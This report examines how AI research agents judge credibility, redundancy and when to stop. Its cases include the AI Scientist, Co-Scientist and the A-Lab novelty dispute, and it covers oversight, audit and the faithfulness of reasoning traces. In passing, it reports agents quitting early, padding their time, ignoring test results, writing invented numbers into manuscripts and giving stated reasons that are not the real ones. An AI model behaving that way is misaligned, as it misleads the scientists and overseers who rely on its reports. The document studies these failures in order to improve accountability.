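# AI agents that decide which research results to trust, which experiments to skip and which inquiries to stop: oversight and accountability

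## Three decisions that research agents make, and why they are hard to check

An AI research agent is a language model, or a system built on one, that receives a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps towards the goal. The tools may be a search engine for scientific papers, a computer that runs code, or a laboratory robot. Course notes from the University of Virginia distinguish agents from chatbots, which answer questions, and copilots, which write code or suggest experiments while a scientist directs the work. An agent plans the research, runs the experiments, analyses the results, revises its plan and writes the report, with little human supervision. The software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, supplies its prompts, tools, memory and stopping conditions.

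Much of research consists of deciding which results look too odd to trust, which experiments would only repeat what the field knows, and which lines of work should end. Agents now make these decisions, often with nobody watching, and a person who wants to check them afterwards may find very little to examine.

### The research loop

Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is probably the smallest complete example. *karpathy/autoresearch*, by turab45, describes it step by step. The goal is to make a small language model better at predicting text. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and computes an error score. It keeps the change if the score improved and reverts it otherwise, then tries something else. It repeats this cycle about a hundred times in a night. The human contributes only a file of instructions.

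Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reproduces a chart of one session in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 improvements, with a caption describing the rest as "correctly discarded". The session can't support that description, because it shows only that the other 68 changes failed to lower the score in a five-minute run. Some of them might have helped in a longer run, or in combination with a change that the agent adopted later, and the loop has no step for retesting them.

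Larger agents repeat the same cycle with more steps. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), an essay from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists them: read the literature, form a hypothesis, design an experiment, build the software or procedure, run it, analyse the result, decide which claims the evidence supports, and report. The agent may return to the design after a failed experiment, or to the hypothesis or the literature after a surprising one.

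*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which carries out research entirely in software, from an idea to a finished manuscript. The system discards ideas that too closely resemble published work. It labels each experimental run "buggy" or "non-buggy", and a misleading figure alone can make it label a run "buggy". At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising branch to continue and drops the others.

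A physical laboratory has to be even more selective. The Brighter Side News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports on a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids. The researchers picked hypotheses on five of the amino acids for the robots to test. In mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate as soon as it appears, at almost no cost. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a person or an AI system has to choose which tests to run.

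The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) ranks research systems by autonomy, based on who makes the decisions. At the second level above purely human work, the AI carries out the research while people decide whether a branch continues, whether outputs are valid and whether results are reliable enough to use. At the next level, those decisions no longer depend on routine human checking. The survey places today's integrated systems, including The AI Scientist, at the lower of these two levels and lists rejection among the things they do worst. That placement seems fair for work that reaches a person, but nobody sees the ideas that an automatic filter has already removed.

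### What the agent decides

A credibility decision is a judgement about whether a result is good enough to count as evidence. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from single-cell biology. An agent looking for a gene that marks one group of cells overlooks contaminating RNA in the sample and accepts a gene's higher reading as a real marker. It then treats the gene as a driver of the cells' behaviour, so the next experiments investigate a signal that came from contamination.

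Huang and colleagues measured such errors by planting defects in some real datasets, leaving matched copies clean, and giving agents both under identical instructions. An agent loses credit for missing a defect and also for rejecting sound data. Eight models together earned perfect scores in 60.8% of these data-checking evaluations, and they lost points partly for rejecting sound data. The eight include GPT-4.1, a much older model that scored far below the rest. The best, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 86.1 out of 100. The method depends on the researchers knowing which copy is clean, and nobody has such a copy outside a benchmark.

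A redundancy decision is a judgement that an idea or experiment is already known, or would add too little to be worth running. DeBardeleben describes a system, studied by Pal and colleagues, that built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the network farther from its starting point, but the system kept finding new long-range connections among the concepts it had. Whether round 1,000 was redundant therefore depends on the measure used, and an agent that skips it has chosen distance over new connections without saying so.

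When an agent decides whether an experiment is redundant, it also relies on a skewed record, because published papers report what worked far more often than what did not. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) says that the deeper knowledge of what does not work is in failed experiments, rejected grants and abandoned notebooks, which a literature search cannot reach.

An agent makes a termination decision when it judges that a line of inquiry, or its own task, should end. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a run by the model qwen3.7-max that lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote no experimental code. It wrote a hypothesis, rejected an alternative, named a result that would refute its idea, and announced that it was stopping.

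Failing to stop is an equally familiar problem. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover known findings, lists both premature termination and endless loops among its error types. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a task on the "courage to quit", in which the agent must read a set of tuning logs and recommend abandoning the direction.

Researchers have tried to prevent early stopping with rules. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) set a minimum experiment time and instructed agents that waiting, administrative checks and repetition merely to fill the hours did not count as research, which suggests that the researchers expected agents to pad their time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) barred agents from starting their papers during the first 48 hours unless a subagent, a helper that the main agent can call on, rated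 the exploration as sufficient. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

An agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built 288 test situations in which the agent should have carried on, for example because a required answer was missing or a cited source did not exist. A rule that relied on the agent's self-check approved 252 of them as complete, the same number as a rule that accepted the agent's statement that it was done. A language model that read the entire record wrongly approved 56, and it withheld approval from half of the cases in which the agent was right to stop. Liu's own method made neither kind of error. It matches every claim to a recorded tool output and recalculates the value against a list of requirements that the agent did not write. However, the tasks were synthetic lookups and sums,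 for which such a list is easy to write, and open-ended research rarely comes with one.

### Oversight, accountability and audit

Oversight, accountability and audit can each exist without the others, though people discussing AI in science use the words almost interchangeably. Oversight is the power and the information to examine a decision and change it. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. An audit is an examination of a decision and its grounds by someone who did not make it.

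The subagent that could lift the 48-hour bar exercised a kind of oversight, because it could examine the exploration and change what happened next. But it could not be held accountable, since nobody can make a subagent bear the consequences of a bad rating. DeBardeleben argues that this is true of present agents generally, and that giving an agent operational control leaves the institution responsible.

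Accountability without oversight is perhaps the more common arrangement. DeBardeleben wants a named institutional owner for every consequential action, even where no person selected the steps that led to it. But an agent team can make thousands of decisions between two human checks, so the owner answers for choices she had no chance to change. If she tries to follow them all, she may receive so many requests that she starts approving them routinely.

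Auditors who examine an agent's work from outside can discredit a paper, but they cannot stop the run that produced it and are not liable for the result. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes how Kim and colleagues examined papers by leading agents and found that most of the papers reported results that did not trace back to the experiment logs.

What an auditor can find depends largely on what the system stored. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes recording at least the candidates an agent considered, their scores, the decisions that selected among them, and each point where a human steered the agent. Scientists seem to want similar information. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, the Allen Institute for AI's account of interviews with 17 researchers, reports that besides checking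 the final answer, researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out.

A manuscript alone gives reviewers little evidence for judging the research behind it. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which people set broad themes and 936 agents chose their own hypotheses, designs and analyses. Running the agents' code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers missed when they read only the manuscripts.

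Some proposals would combine the three functions. Eren and Perez (2025), in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend independent bodies to review autonomous experiments, modeled on universities' existing ethics and biosafety committees. Approval would require human override and audit logs. Such a body would still have to decide which of many thousands of log entries to read.

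### Errors that leave nothing to test

Suppose an agent screens 1,000 hypotheses for a laboratory, and 50 of them are true. The agent is decent at its job. It keeps 80% of the true hypotheses and only 10% of the false ones. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic is general.)

| | Agent keeps | Agent drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| False hypotheses | 95 | 855 | 950 |
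| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The laboratory tests the 135 hypotheses that the agent recommends. It can identify the 95 false ones, at some expense, and will learn that about 30% of the agent's recommendations hold up. But the 10 true hypotheses among the 865 that the agent dropped go unnoticed because nobody tests them.

The laboratory also cannot work out from its results how many true hypotheses the agent discarded. If the original thousand had contained 140 true hypotheses, and the agent had kept 40 and dropped 100, the laboratory would still have received 40 true and 95 false hypotheses to test. Everything it can measure would look the same, even though the agent had discarded ten times as many true hypotheses.

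Judging the agent by its visible record can make things worse. A stricter agent might keep 40% of the true hypotheses and 2% of the false ones. It would pass on 20 true and 19 false hypotheses, so just over half of its recommendations would succeed, compared with 30% before. A manager who compares success rates will prefer this agent, even though it discards 30 of the 50 true hypotheses.

There are reasons not to be too alarmed. The first agent spared the laboratory 855 useless tests, and a laboratory with slow and expensive experiments could not run all 1,000 anyway. Another group may also have, and keep, a true idea that an agent drops. This is less reassuring if the other group uses a similar agent, because DeBardeleben warns that models with shared training data can agree on the same mistake. A test can expose a false result that an agent has accepted, but if nobody runs that test, the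 result can remain unchallenged in the literature.

An agent can also discard a true hypothesis because of a bad experiment. *FIRE-Bench* includes among its error types runs with too few samples to show a pattern. If the agent takes the null result as evidence that there is no effect, it seems to have a reason to stop that line of inquiry. The 936 agents in the Times Higher Education report frequently overstated null findings when their evaluation relied only on the manuscript text.

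Finding the true hypotheses among the discarded ones by checking them all is hard, because in the example only about one in 87 is true. DeBardeleben recommends keeping records of rejected and failed proposals, which at least preserves them. Medicine and particle physics have both found ways to re-examine some of what they discard.

### The reasons an agent gives

Most agents leave a reasoning trace, which consists of the text the agent writes as it works, its tool calls and their outputs. If the scaffold logs a tool call as it happens, the log is evidence that the agent ran a certain search and received certain papers. The agent's text deserves less trust because it comes from the same model that made the decision.

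Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason is the one that produced the decision. Suppose an agent drops a hypothesis and writes that earlier work has already settled it. If the search log shows only three papers, none of them on the subject, a reviewer can tell that the reason is false. But suppose one of the papers does settle the question, and the agent would have dropped the hypothesis anyway because it was instructed to favour cheap experiments. The stated reason is then true and relevant but unfaithful. To detect this, a reviewer would have to change the evidence and see whether the decision changes, because even a careful reading of the trace will not reveal it. Experiments on how agents treat evidence give reason to worry. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents make claims without testing them and ignore test results.

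A reviewer who distrusts an agent's explanation for accepting a result can still repeat the experiment, but when the agent drops a hypothesis, its trace may be the only record left to check.

The cases below examine decisions that agents made in a robotic laboratory, in systems that generate hypotheses and papers, and in AI companies' own research, as well as agents' decisions to declare their own work finished. Each case covers who could check the decision, what evidence they could use, and what the check found. The report then describes auditing methods, including the two older practices from medicine and physics, and the rules that determine which people and institutions are accountable for the outcome.

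## A-Lab: a robotic laboratory that judged its own results

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It mixes powders, heats them, and uses software to decide whether the product is the target compound. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and called the compounds novel. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that none of them was new. Szymanski's group has since withdrawn the claim of novelty and cut the count to 36.

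The A-Lab of 2023 used separate programs to propose recipes, read the measurements and pick the next experiment. These programs were narrower than the agents described above, in which a language model chooses its own steps. But software still decided which results to trust, and the group published enough for outsiders to check those decisions.

### From target to verdict

The group drew its targets from the Materials Project, a database of crystal structures with calculated properties. It took entries that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so and that were absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known crystals. It then removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. Of the remaining 432 candidates, 146 looked stable in air, and the group chose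 58 whose ingredients it could easily get. To the group's knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58.

For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five sets of starting powders, by analogy with known materials. Another model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, held them at that temperature for four hours, ground the product and scanned it for eight minutes in an X-ray diffractometer. Software identified the compounds in the sample and estimated each one's share of the weight. If the target made up more than half, the laboratory counted the synthesis as a success and stopped working on that target. Otherwise, an algorithm called ARROWS3 chose another recipe, until one succeeded or the recipes ran out.

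A-Lab therefore used a single threshold, 50% by weight, to decide both whether to trust a result and whether to continue. In the supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, as the corrected paper is now titled, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues describe this process for several targets. The first four recipes for the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C, all four produced the same two intermediate compounds, which would release little energy by reacting to form the target. ARROWS3 then tried two more sets of powders, one of which gave a 75% yield at 1,000 °C, and the campaign ended there.

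The algorithm also skipped tests it judged redundant. If two sets of powders formed the same intermediates at low temperature, it inferred that they would also end up the same at higher temperatures. For CaTiNiP₂O₉, an earlier observation that calcium hydroxide turns into calcium oxide below 700 °C eliminated 24 of the 72 possible experiments. The rest soon converged on two reaction pathways, neither of which produced the compound. Such inferences could cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%, but they depend on the software identifying the intermediates correctly. If it misread a pattern, it could skip an experiment that would have worked.

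The group retried 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab had failed to make, this time by hand. They heated six of them to higher temperatures and reground and reheated the other five. Two succeeded, Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂ and Mg₃NiO₄. The software could not have found these fixes because its options did not include regrinding or heating above the original temperature.

### How software reads a diffraction pattern

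A crystal is a small arrangement of atoms, repeated many times. X-rays that bounce off parallel planes of atoms reinforce one another only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law, nλ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between planes, θ is the angle between the beam and the planes, and n is a whole number. A scan across many angles produces a row of peaks. Their positions show the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A scan of a mixture shows the patterns of all its ingredients overlaid.

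A-Lab interpreted these patterns in two steps. For each target, Szymanski and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known crystals that share its elements. They calculated the target's pattern from its predicted structure because the laboratory had no measured one. To read a real sample, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of certain connections switched off, and took the most common answer. Its confidence was the share of versions that gave that answer. High confidence therefore meant that the versions agreed on the best match among the candidates, which does not make the match reliable if the right candidate is missing from the list or has almost the same pattern as the target.

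The second step was Rietveld refinement, the usual way to test a proposed structure against a powder pattern. It starts from the structure and calculates the pattern it should produce. It then adjusts quantities such as the size of the repeating unit, the grain size and the proportion of each compound until the calculated curve lies as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining gap is

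R_wp = √[ Σ wᵢ (observedᵢ − calculatedᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ observedᵢ² ]

where the sums run over every angle in the scan and the weights wᵢ give more influence to the more precise measurements. A low value means that the proposed structure can account for the data. Another structure might account for them equally well.

Crystallographers usually steer this process themselves. A-Lab instead used a program trained by reinforcement learning, which was rewarded for lowering R_wp and penalized for crashing the fitting software or taking too many steps without improvement. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, according to their supplement. They tested it on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide, and it recovered the proportions reasonably well. A-Lab then used it on targets that spanned 33 elements. Such limited training and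 testing provide little basis for trusting its results, and the reward did not encourage it to look for a different compound that might fit better.

### Why a known compound can look new

A crystal containing two metals, such as magnesium and nickel, is ordered if each metal has its own positions in the repeating unit, and disordered if the two share the same positions at random. Disorder is very common, and chemists often use it to tune a material's properties.

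The calculations behind the Materials Project cannot put three quarters of a magnesium atom and one quarter of a nickel atom in the same place, so the database represents every compound as ordered. A mixed crystal that chemists have known for decades can therefore have an ordered, previously unreported counterpart in the database. A laboratory that tries to make this "new" compound may well produce the known mixed crystal instead.

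An X-ray scan can often distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one, because ordering usually adds peaks or changes their heights. The predicted ordered crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two targets that the group rescued by hand, should have a peak near 21.1°, but Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in the published pattern. The size of the repeating unit also suggested a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. In such mixtures, the edge of the repeating cube shrinks roughly in proportion to the nickel content, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's own structure file gave 4.20311, which implies a nickel share of (4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718), or about 26%, close to the 25% in the recipe.

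An X-ray scan sometimes cannot distinguish between two arrangements of the same atoms. Tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so swapping them barely changes the pattern. One of A-Lab's claimed compounds was Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃. The ICSD already listed a disordered crystal with the same ratio of elements, Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, and the two calculated patterns are almost identical. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with the known compound plus some tin dioxide.

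### The critique

Leeman and colleagues, chemists at Princeton University and University College London, reviewed all 43 claimed products, 41 made by the robots and two made by hand. By A-Lab's own classification, 36 were full successes, including both handmade compounds, and seven were partial, with less than half of the sample's weight in the target compound. Seven of the 41 successes in the headline had therefore missed the laboratory's own threshold.

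Among the 36 full successes, the critics found at least one of four problems in 35.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated curve fits the measured pattern very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure in the fit differs from the one that the paper claims | 8 |
| A disordered version is already known, and nothing shows that the sample is ordered | 24 |
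| The identification is right, but the ICSD already lists the compound | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one problem, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. The critics still concluded that nothing in the set was new when the paper appeared. They acknowledged that three of the known compounds had entered the literature only after the ICSD snapshot used for the predictions, so those compounds could not have been in the prediction software's data.

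They also objected to how A-Lab tested its claims. They argued that because so many materials are already known, a pattern that matches the predicted compound proves little until someone has tried to explain it with known materials, including leftover ingredients. They called the 50% threshold anomalous. Solid-state chemists normally try to make a nearly pure sample before they announce a new material, partly because impurities make it hard to measure the new material's composition.

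The critics took the measured patterns from plots in the paper's supplementary information, using software that turns images back into numbers. The software had trouble with the green dots that marked the measurements, so they rebuilt each curve by adding the plotted fit to the plotted error. They acknowledge that this gives worse data than the originals and that others could improve on their fits. The poorer data matter little for the 18 badly fitted patterns, where the missing peaks are visible in the original plots, but more where two explanations fit about equally well. For the tin compound, the critics argue that a known material explains the data, so there is no need to propose a new one. That is a good reason to reject the claim of a discovery, but it doesn't prove that the sample was disordered.

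*Nature* accepted the claim after nearly five months of review and published the A-Lab paper online on 29 November 2023. On 8 January, 40 days later, the critics posted a preprint disputing the claim, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024).

### The correction

The formal answer came about two years after the critique. It is the 2026 publication that later work on the dispute cites, including *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed the new analysis. They dropped one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. (These 36 are not the same set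 as the 36 full successes that the critics examined.)

| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by A-Lab | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The group wrote that readers could misinterpret its original novelty claims, which were meant to say that the materials were new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". The original paper defined its targets as new to the laboratory, but it also had "novel materials" in its title and stated that 52 of the 58 targets had no known synthesis reports, which implies that those 52 were new to science. The corrected article, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), drops that sentence and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many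 of the targets. A one-line summary above the article on PubMed Central, a public archive of papers, still credits A-Lab with discovering 41 novel compounds.

The claim that A-Lab made the materials has held up better, partly because of how the corrected article defines success. It counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. A sample of a well-known disordered crystal can therefore count as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would call it a misidentification because the metals in the predicted compound were ordered.

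The rule is reasonable for a laboratory that wants to learn which recipes work. In its manual analysis, the group also ran the test that the critics had asked for, checking for each sample whether any known compound other than the target could explain the peaks. It reports that in the 36 confirmed cases the fit was satisfactory only with the target included. But if what counts as the target may be disordered, passing this test doesn't show that it is new. The group also concedes in the corrected article that many samples contain prominent by-products, so a compound counted as made was not necessarily pure.

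### Whether a person in the loop would have caught it

A-Lab already had people checking some of its results by hand, when the automated fit was poor. If the person analysing the pattern suspected disorder, the group refitted it with a disordered version of the target and still counted the result as a success. The structure in the fit therefore differed from the structure in the paper, which is the problem the critics found in eight compounds. Noticing the disorder should have led the group to ask whether the disordered compound was already known. According to Leeman and colleagues, in most such cases it was in the ICSD.

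The two compounds that researchers rescued by grinding and heating the samples themselves are evidence against human checking as well. The critics found that one was already in the ICSD and the other was the familiar mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides.

A person with different instructions would probably have done better. Anyone looking at the pattern for the claimed compound KMn₃O₆ could have seen that the fit missed some of the main peaks. For the tin compound, a search of the ICSD for disordered crystals with the same elements would have turned up the known one, though a closer look at the pattern would not have helped. The group would have needed a different measurement to establish that the tin and antimony were ordered.

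The timing of the check matters too. A-Lab ran 355 experiments in 17 days, about 21 a day, and it would have been much slower if a crystallographer had had to approve each one before the next could start. But only 41 results became claims in the paper, and an expert could have refitted those 41 patterns after the robots had finished, without delaying any experiments. The group eventually did this for the correction.

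### The same decision in later laboratories

A-Lab is still running, and it now has a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. People refine the machines, set the direction of the research and decide what to test next. Sisson takes what happened with the *Nature* paper as a sign that people still have to verify and interpret the results. At 100 times human speed, though, people can closely check only a small share of the results, so it matters which ones they choose.

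More instruments can make the automated verdict more reliable. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (2024) describes a laboratory where robots carry samples between machines and workflows use at least two analytical techniques, including nuclear magnetic resonance and mass spectrometry. These techniques respond to different properties of a molecule, so one may reveal an error in the other. *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* describes the software that chooses the next step there as a "heuristic reaction planner", meaning that it follows rules of thumb. A chemist can read such rules and object to one before the robots start.

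A-Lab judged its results by X-ray diffraction alone. The corrected article recommends that future laboratories add electron microscopy and mass spectrometry, along with software that handles impurities better. Leeman and colleagues point out that several chemical societies already require a measurement of composition for any newly reported material. For the magnesium and nickel sample, however, that measurement would have shown three parts magnesium to one part nickel whether or not the metals were ordered.

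Whether a compound is new depends on what other people have already made, so no instrument can establish it alone. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* proposes that a robotic laboratory store the rule it used to judge novelty and the set of known materials it searched alongside the X-ray file, so that a later critic can tell whether an error came from the measurement or the comparison.

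## The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist: deciding what is already known and what is not worth testing

A-Lab wrongly classified known compounds as new, but it had made samples, so critics could examine their diffraction patterns. Some research agents judge novelty before any experiment, so if they wrongly reject an idea, there is no experimental data to examine.

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, searches the literature for each of its ideas and discards, without testing, any that look similar to existing work. Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, ranks hypotheses against one another so that scientists can test a few from the top of the list, and those ranked lower may never be tested.

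### How the AI Scientist labels an idea as new

The early version of the AI Scientist starts from a template, a working program that a person wrote, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare's works. A language model proposes extensions to the ideas already in its archive and gives each new idea a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and scores from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. According to Lu and colleagues, the system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds and can adjust its search terms after each one.

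*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports that each query returns at most ten papers, and that the model sees their titles, abstracts and publication details. If the model finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel. Poor search terms can therefore lead it to label an idea novel when the literature already covers it. The novelty label affects what the system does next, but the three scores appeared to make no difference.

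The newer version needs no template. It drafts proposals that resemble a paper's abstract and searches the literature while revising them, so much of the filtering happens during drafting. If the model rewrites an idea because it found a similar paper, an auditor who counts only discarded proposals will miss the change.

### How the newer version abandons experiments

The newer version explores several experiments in parallel, organized as a tree. Each node is one attempt, with its plan, code, results and charts. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan and the code, and the system runs the code for up to an hour. The system labels the node "buggy" if the code crashes or if the model that inspects the charts finds a fault, even one as minor as a missing legend.

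The system then chooses which nodes to extend. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, GPT-4o picks a working node based on its performance, how its training went and the quality of its charts. Each chosen node gets a child, a repaired or improved version of the experiment. A node the system never chooses gets no further work, even though nothing has shown that the approach fails.

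A run has four stages: building a first prototype, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. The prototype stage ends when the code works. Tuning ends when training has stabilised and the code has run on at least two datasets. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out, so the agent can't end them early by declaring its work finished.

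A language model picks one branch at the end of each stage. It makes its first choice before any tuning, so an approach that needs careful tuning can lose to one that works moderately well without it. Each node keeps its code, error messages and measurements, so a person could in principle restart an abandoned branch and see where it led.

People also made some of these choices. Lu and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at every stage before submitting three of the system's manuscripts to a conference workshop. Reviewers scored one of the three above the average acceptance threshold. The team argues that the system would have produced the same papers without this selection, but among others and at a higher total cost. That is a fair defence of the submitted papers, but one success in three is weak evidence about the ideas that the model or the team dropped.

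### An independent test of the early version

Beel and colleagues tested the template version with the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. An undergraduate with basic knowledge of machine learning set up the system. The team asked for ways to save energy in recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. They supplied two starting ideas and a template that trained one simple algorithm on film ratings. The system generated ten more ideas.

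The AI Scientist labelled all 12 ideas as novel. At least four were not:

- micro-batching, a known way of dividing up the data during training;
- hybrid matrix factorization, a known type of recommender;
- adaptive learning rates, one of the team's starting ideas;
- e-fold cross-validation, the other starting idea, which tests a model with fewer repetitions than the standard method.

The two starting ideas are the best evidence, because the team knew beforehand that neither was really new. Semantic Scholar held papers that used the exact name "e-fold cross-validation", but the system's manuscript on the subject didn't cite them. In earlier trials, however, the check had occasionally labelled an idea as known.

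Five of the 12 experiments never ran because the AI Scientist could not fix its own code. Two of these involved micro-batching and hybrid matrix factorization, established techniques that the system had mistaken for new ones. It dropped both because of the coding failures, without testing whether they work.

The system wrote manuscripts about the other seven experiments, and four of the manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Its automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven. The reviewer raised some valid criticisms, such as the use of a single small dataset, but missed the most serious errors.

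This was a small study with one dataset, one topic and one template, as Beel and colleagues acknowledge, and it used a model that is now old. It shows that the literature check could fail on easy cases. It can't show how often the check discards ideas that really are new, because the check discarded none of the 12 ideas.

### Newer tests find the opposite error

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) audited seven novelty checks, including those of both versions of the AI Scientist. The checks ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than the one in the earlier evaluation.

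To get ideas that were certainly already known, they disguised each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring. They then put the original paper in a collection of up to 20 papers that the check could search.

To get ideas that were probably new, the team had a model generate 3,000 proposals from 30 papers presented at a 2025 conference. Another model compared each proposal with papers from before and after March 2026. The team then drew 400 proposals where this model found none of the proposal's contributions in the earlier papers but at least one in the later papers. A check that rejects one of these 400 has rejected something that researchers went on to do.

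They also inserted one published contribution into each of 100 new ideas. A good check should keep these, since most research combines old parts with new ones. The table shows four of the checks. CoI-Agent is another research system, and ClaimNov is the check that Liu and colleagues propose.

| Novelty check | Disguised copies rejected, out of 380 | The same copies rejected after removal of the original, out of 380 | Ideas rejected that researchers later pursued | New ideas with one borrowed part that the check kept, out of 100 |
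|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, template version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 18 |
| AI Scientist, newer version | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 29 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 |

The template version's check caught every disguised copy, but it also rejected just over half of the ideas that researchers later pursued. When the original paper was no longer in the collection, the check still rejected about a quarter of the copies, although no remaining paper contained the idea.

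This is the opposite of what the earlier evaluation found, and the newer model may explain only part of the difference. Liu and colleagues gave each check a short list of papers that included the right one. In normal use the AI Scientist has to find that paper among millions, and this search seems to have failed with e-fold cross-validation. A newer model could therefore still miss known work, and it could also reject new work when it reads something loosely similar.

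The newer version of the AI Scientist normally gives no final verdict on novelty, so the auditors added an instruction to produce one, and its 39.2% figure describes that modified check. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be correct rejections, because the model that decided which ideas were new compared each one with only the eight nearest earlier papers and could have missed a match elsewhere. The auditors also have their own product to promote, ClaimNov, though it performed about as well as CoI-Agent in statistical tests that account for related proposals. Even so, CoI-Agent caught nearly all the copies and rejected few of the ideas that were later pursued, so a check can be effective without rejecting half of those ideas.

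The audit also used older conference submissions in which a human reviewer had disputed the novelty of one contribution. The template version's check rejected a higher share of the submissions that the conference had accepted (53%) than of those that the conference had turned down (40%).

ClaimNov breaks a proposal into separate claims, looks for earlier work on each, and passes the list to a model for a verdict. When Liu and colleagues replaced the list with the nearest abstracts, the same model rejected 11.8% of the ideas that were later pursued, up from 1.5% with the list. The list also makes a rejection easier for a person to check, because it shows the earlier paper and the claim that paper covers.

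### How Co-Scientist reviews and groups hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several agents running on Gemini 2.0. A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in plain language, and the agents divide the work. A Generation agent reads papers and proposes hypotheses, which a Reflection agent reviews.

The first review uses no search tool and is meant to discard flawed, unoriginal or unsuitable hypotheses quickly. Tests by Gottweis and colleagues suggest that it works poorly. They gave the Reflection agent ideas from published papers, which should have scored low for novelty and high for correctness. With a search tool, the agent's average scores out of 10 were 2.38 for novelty and 8.46 for correctness. Without one, they were 6.14 and 7.4.

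The inflated novelty scores do limited harm, because the next review includes a full literature search and can catch hypotheses wrongly rated as novel. The lower marks for correctness are more worrying, because if the first review discards a sound hypothesis, it never reaches a later review.

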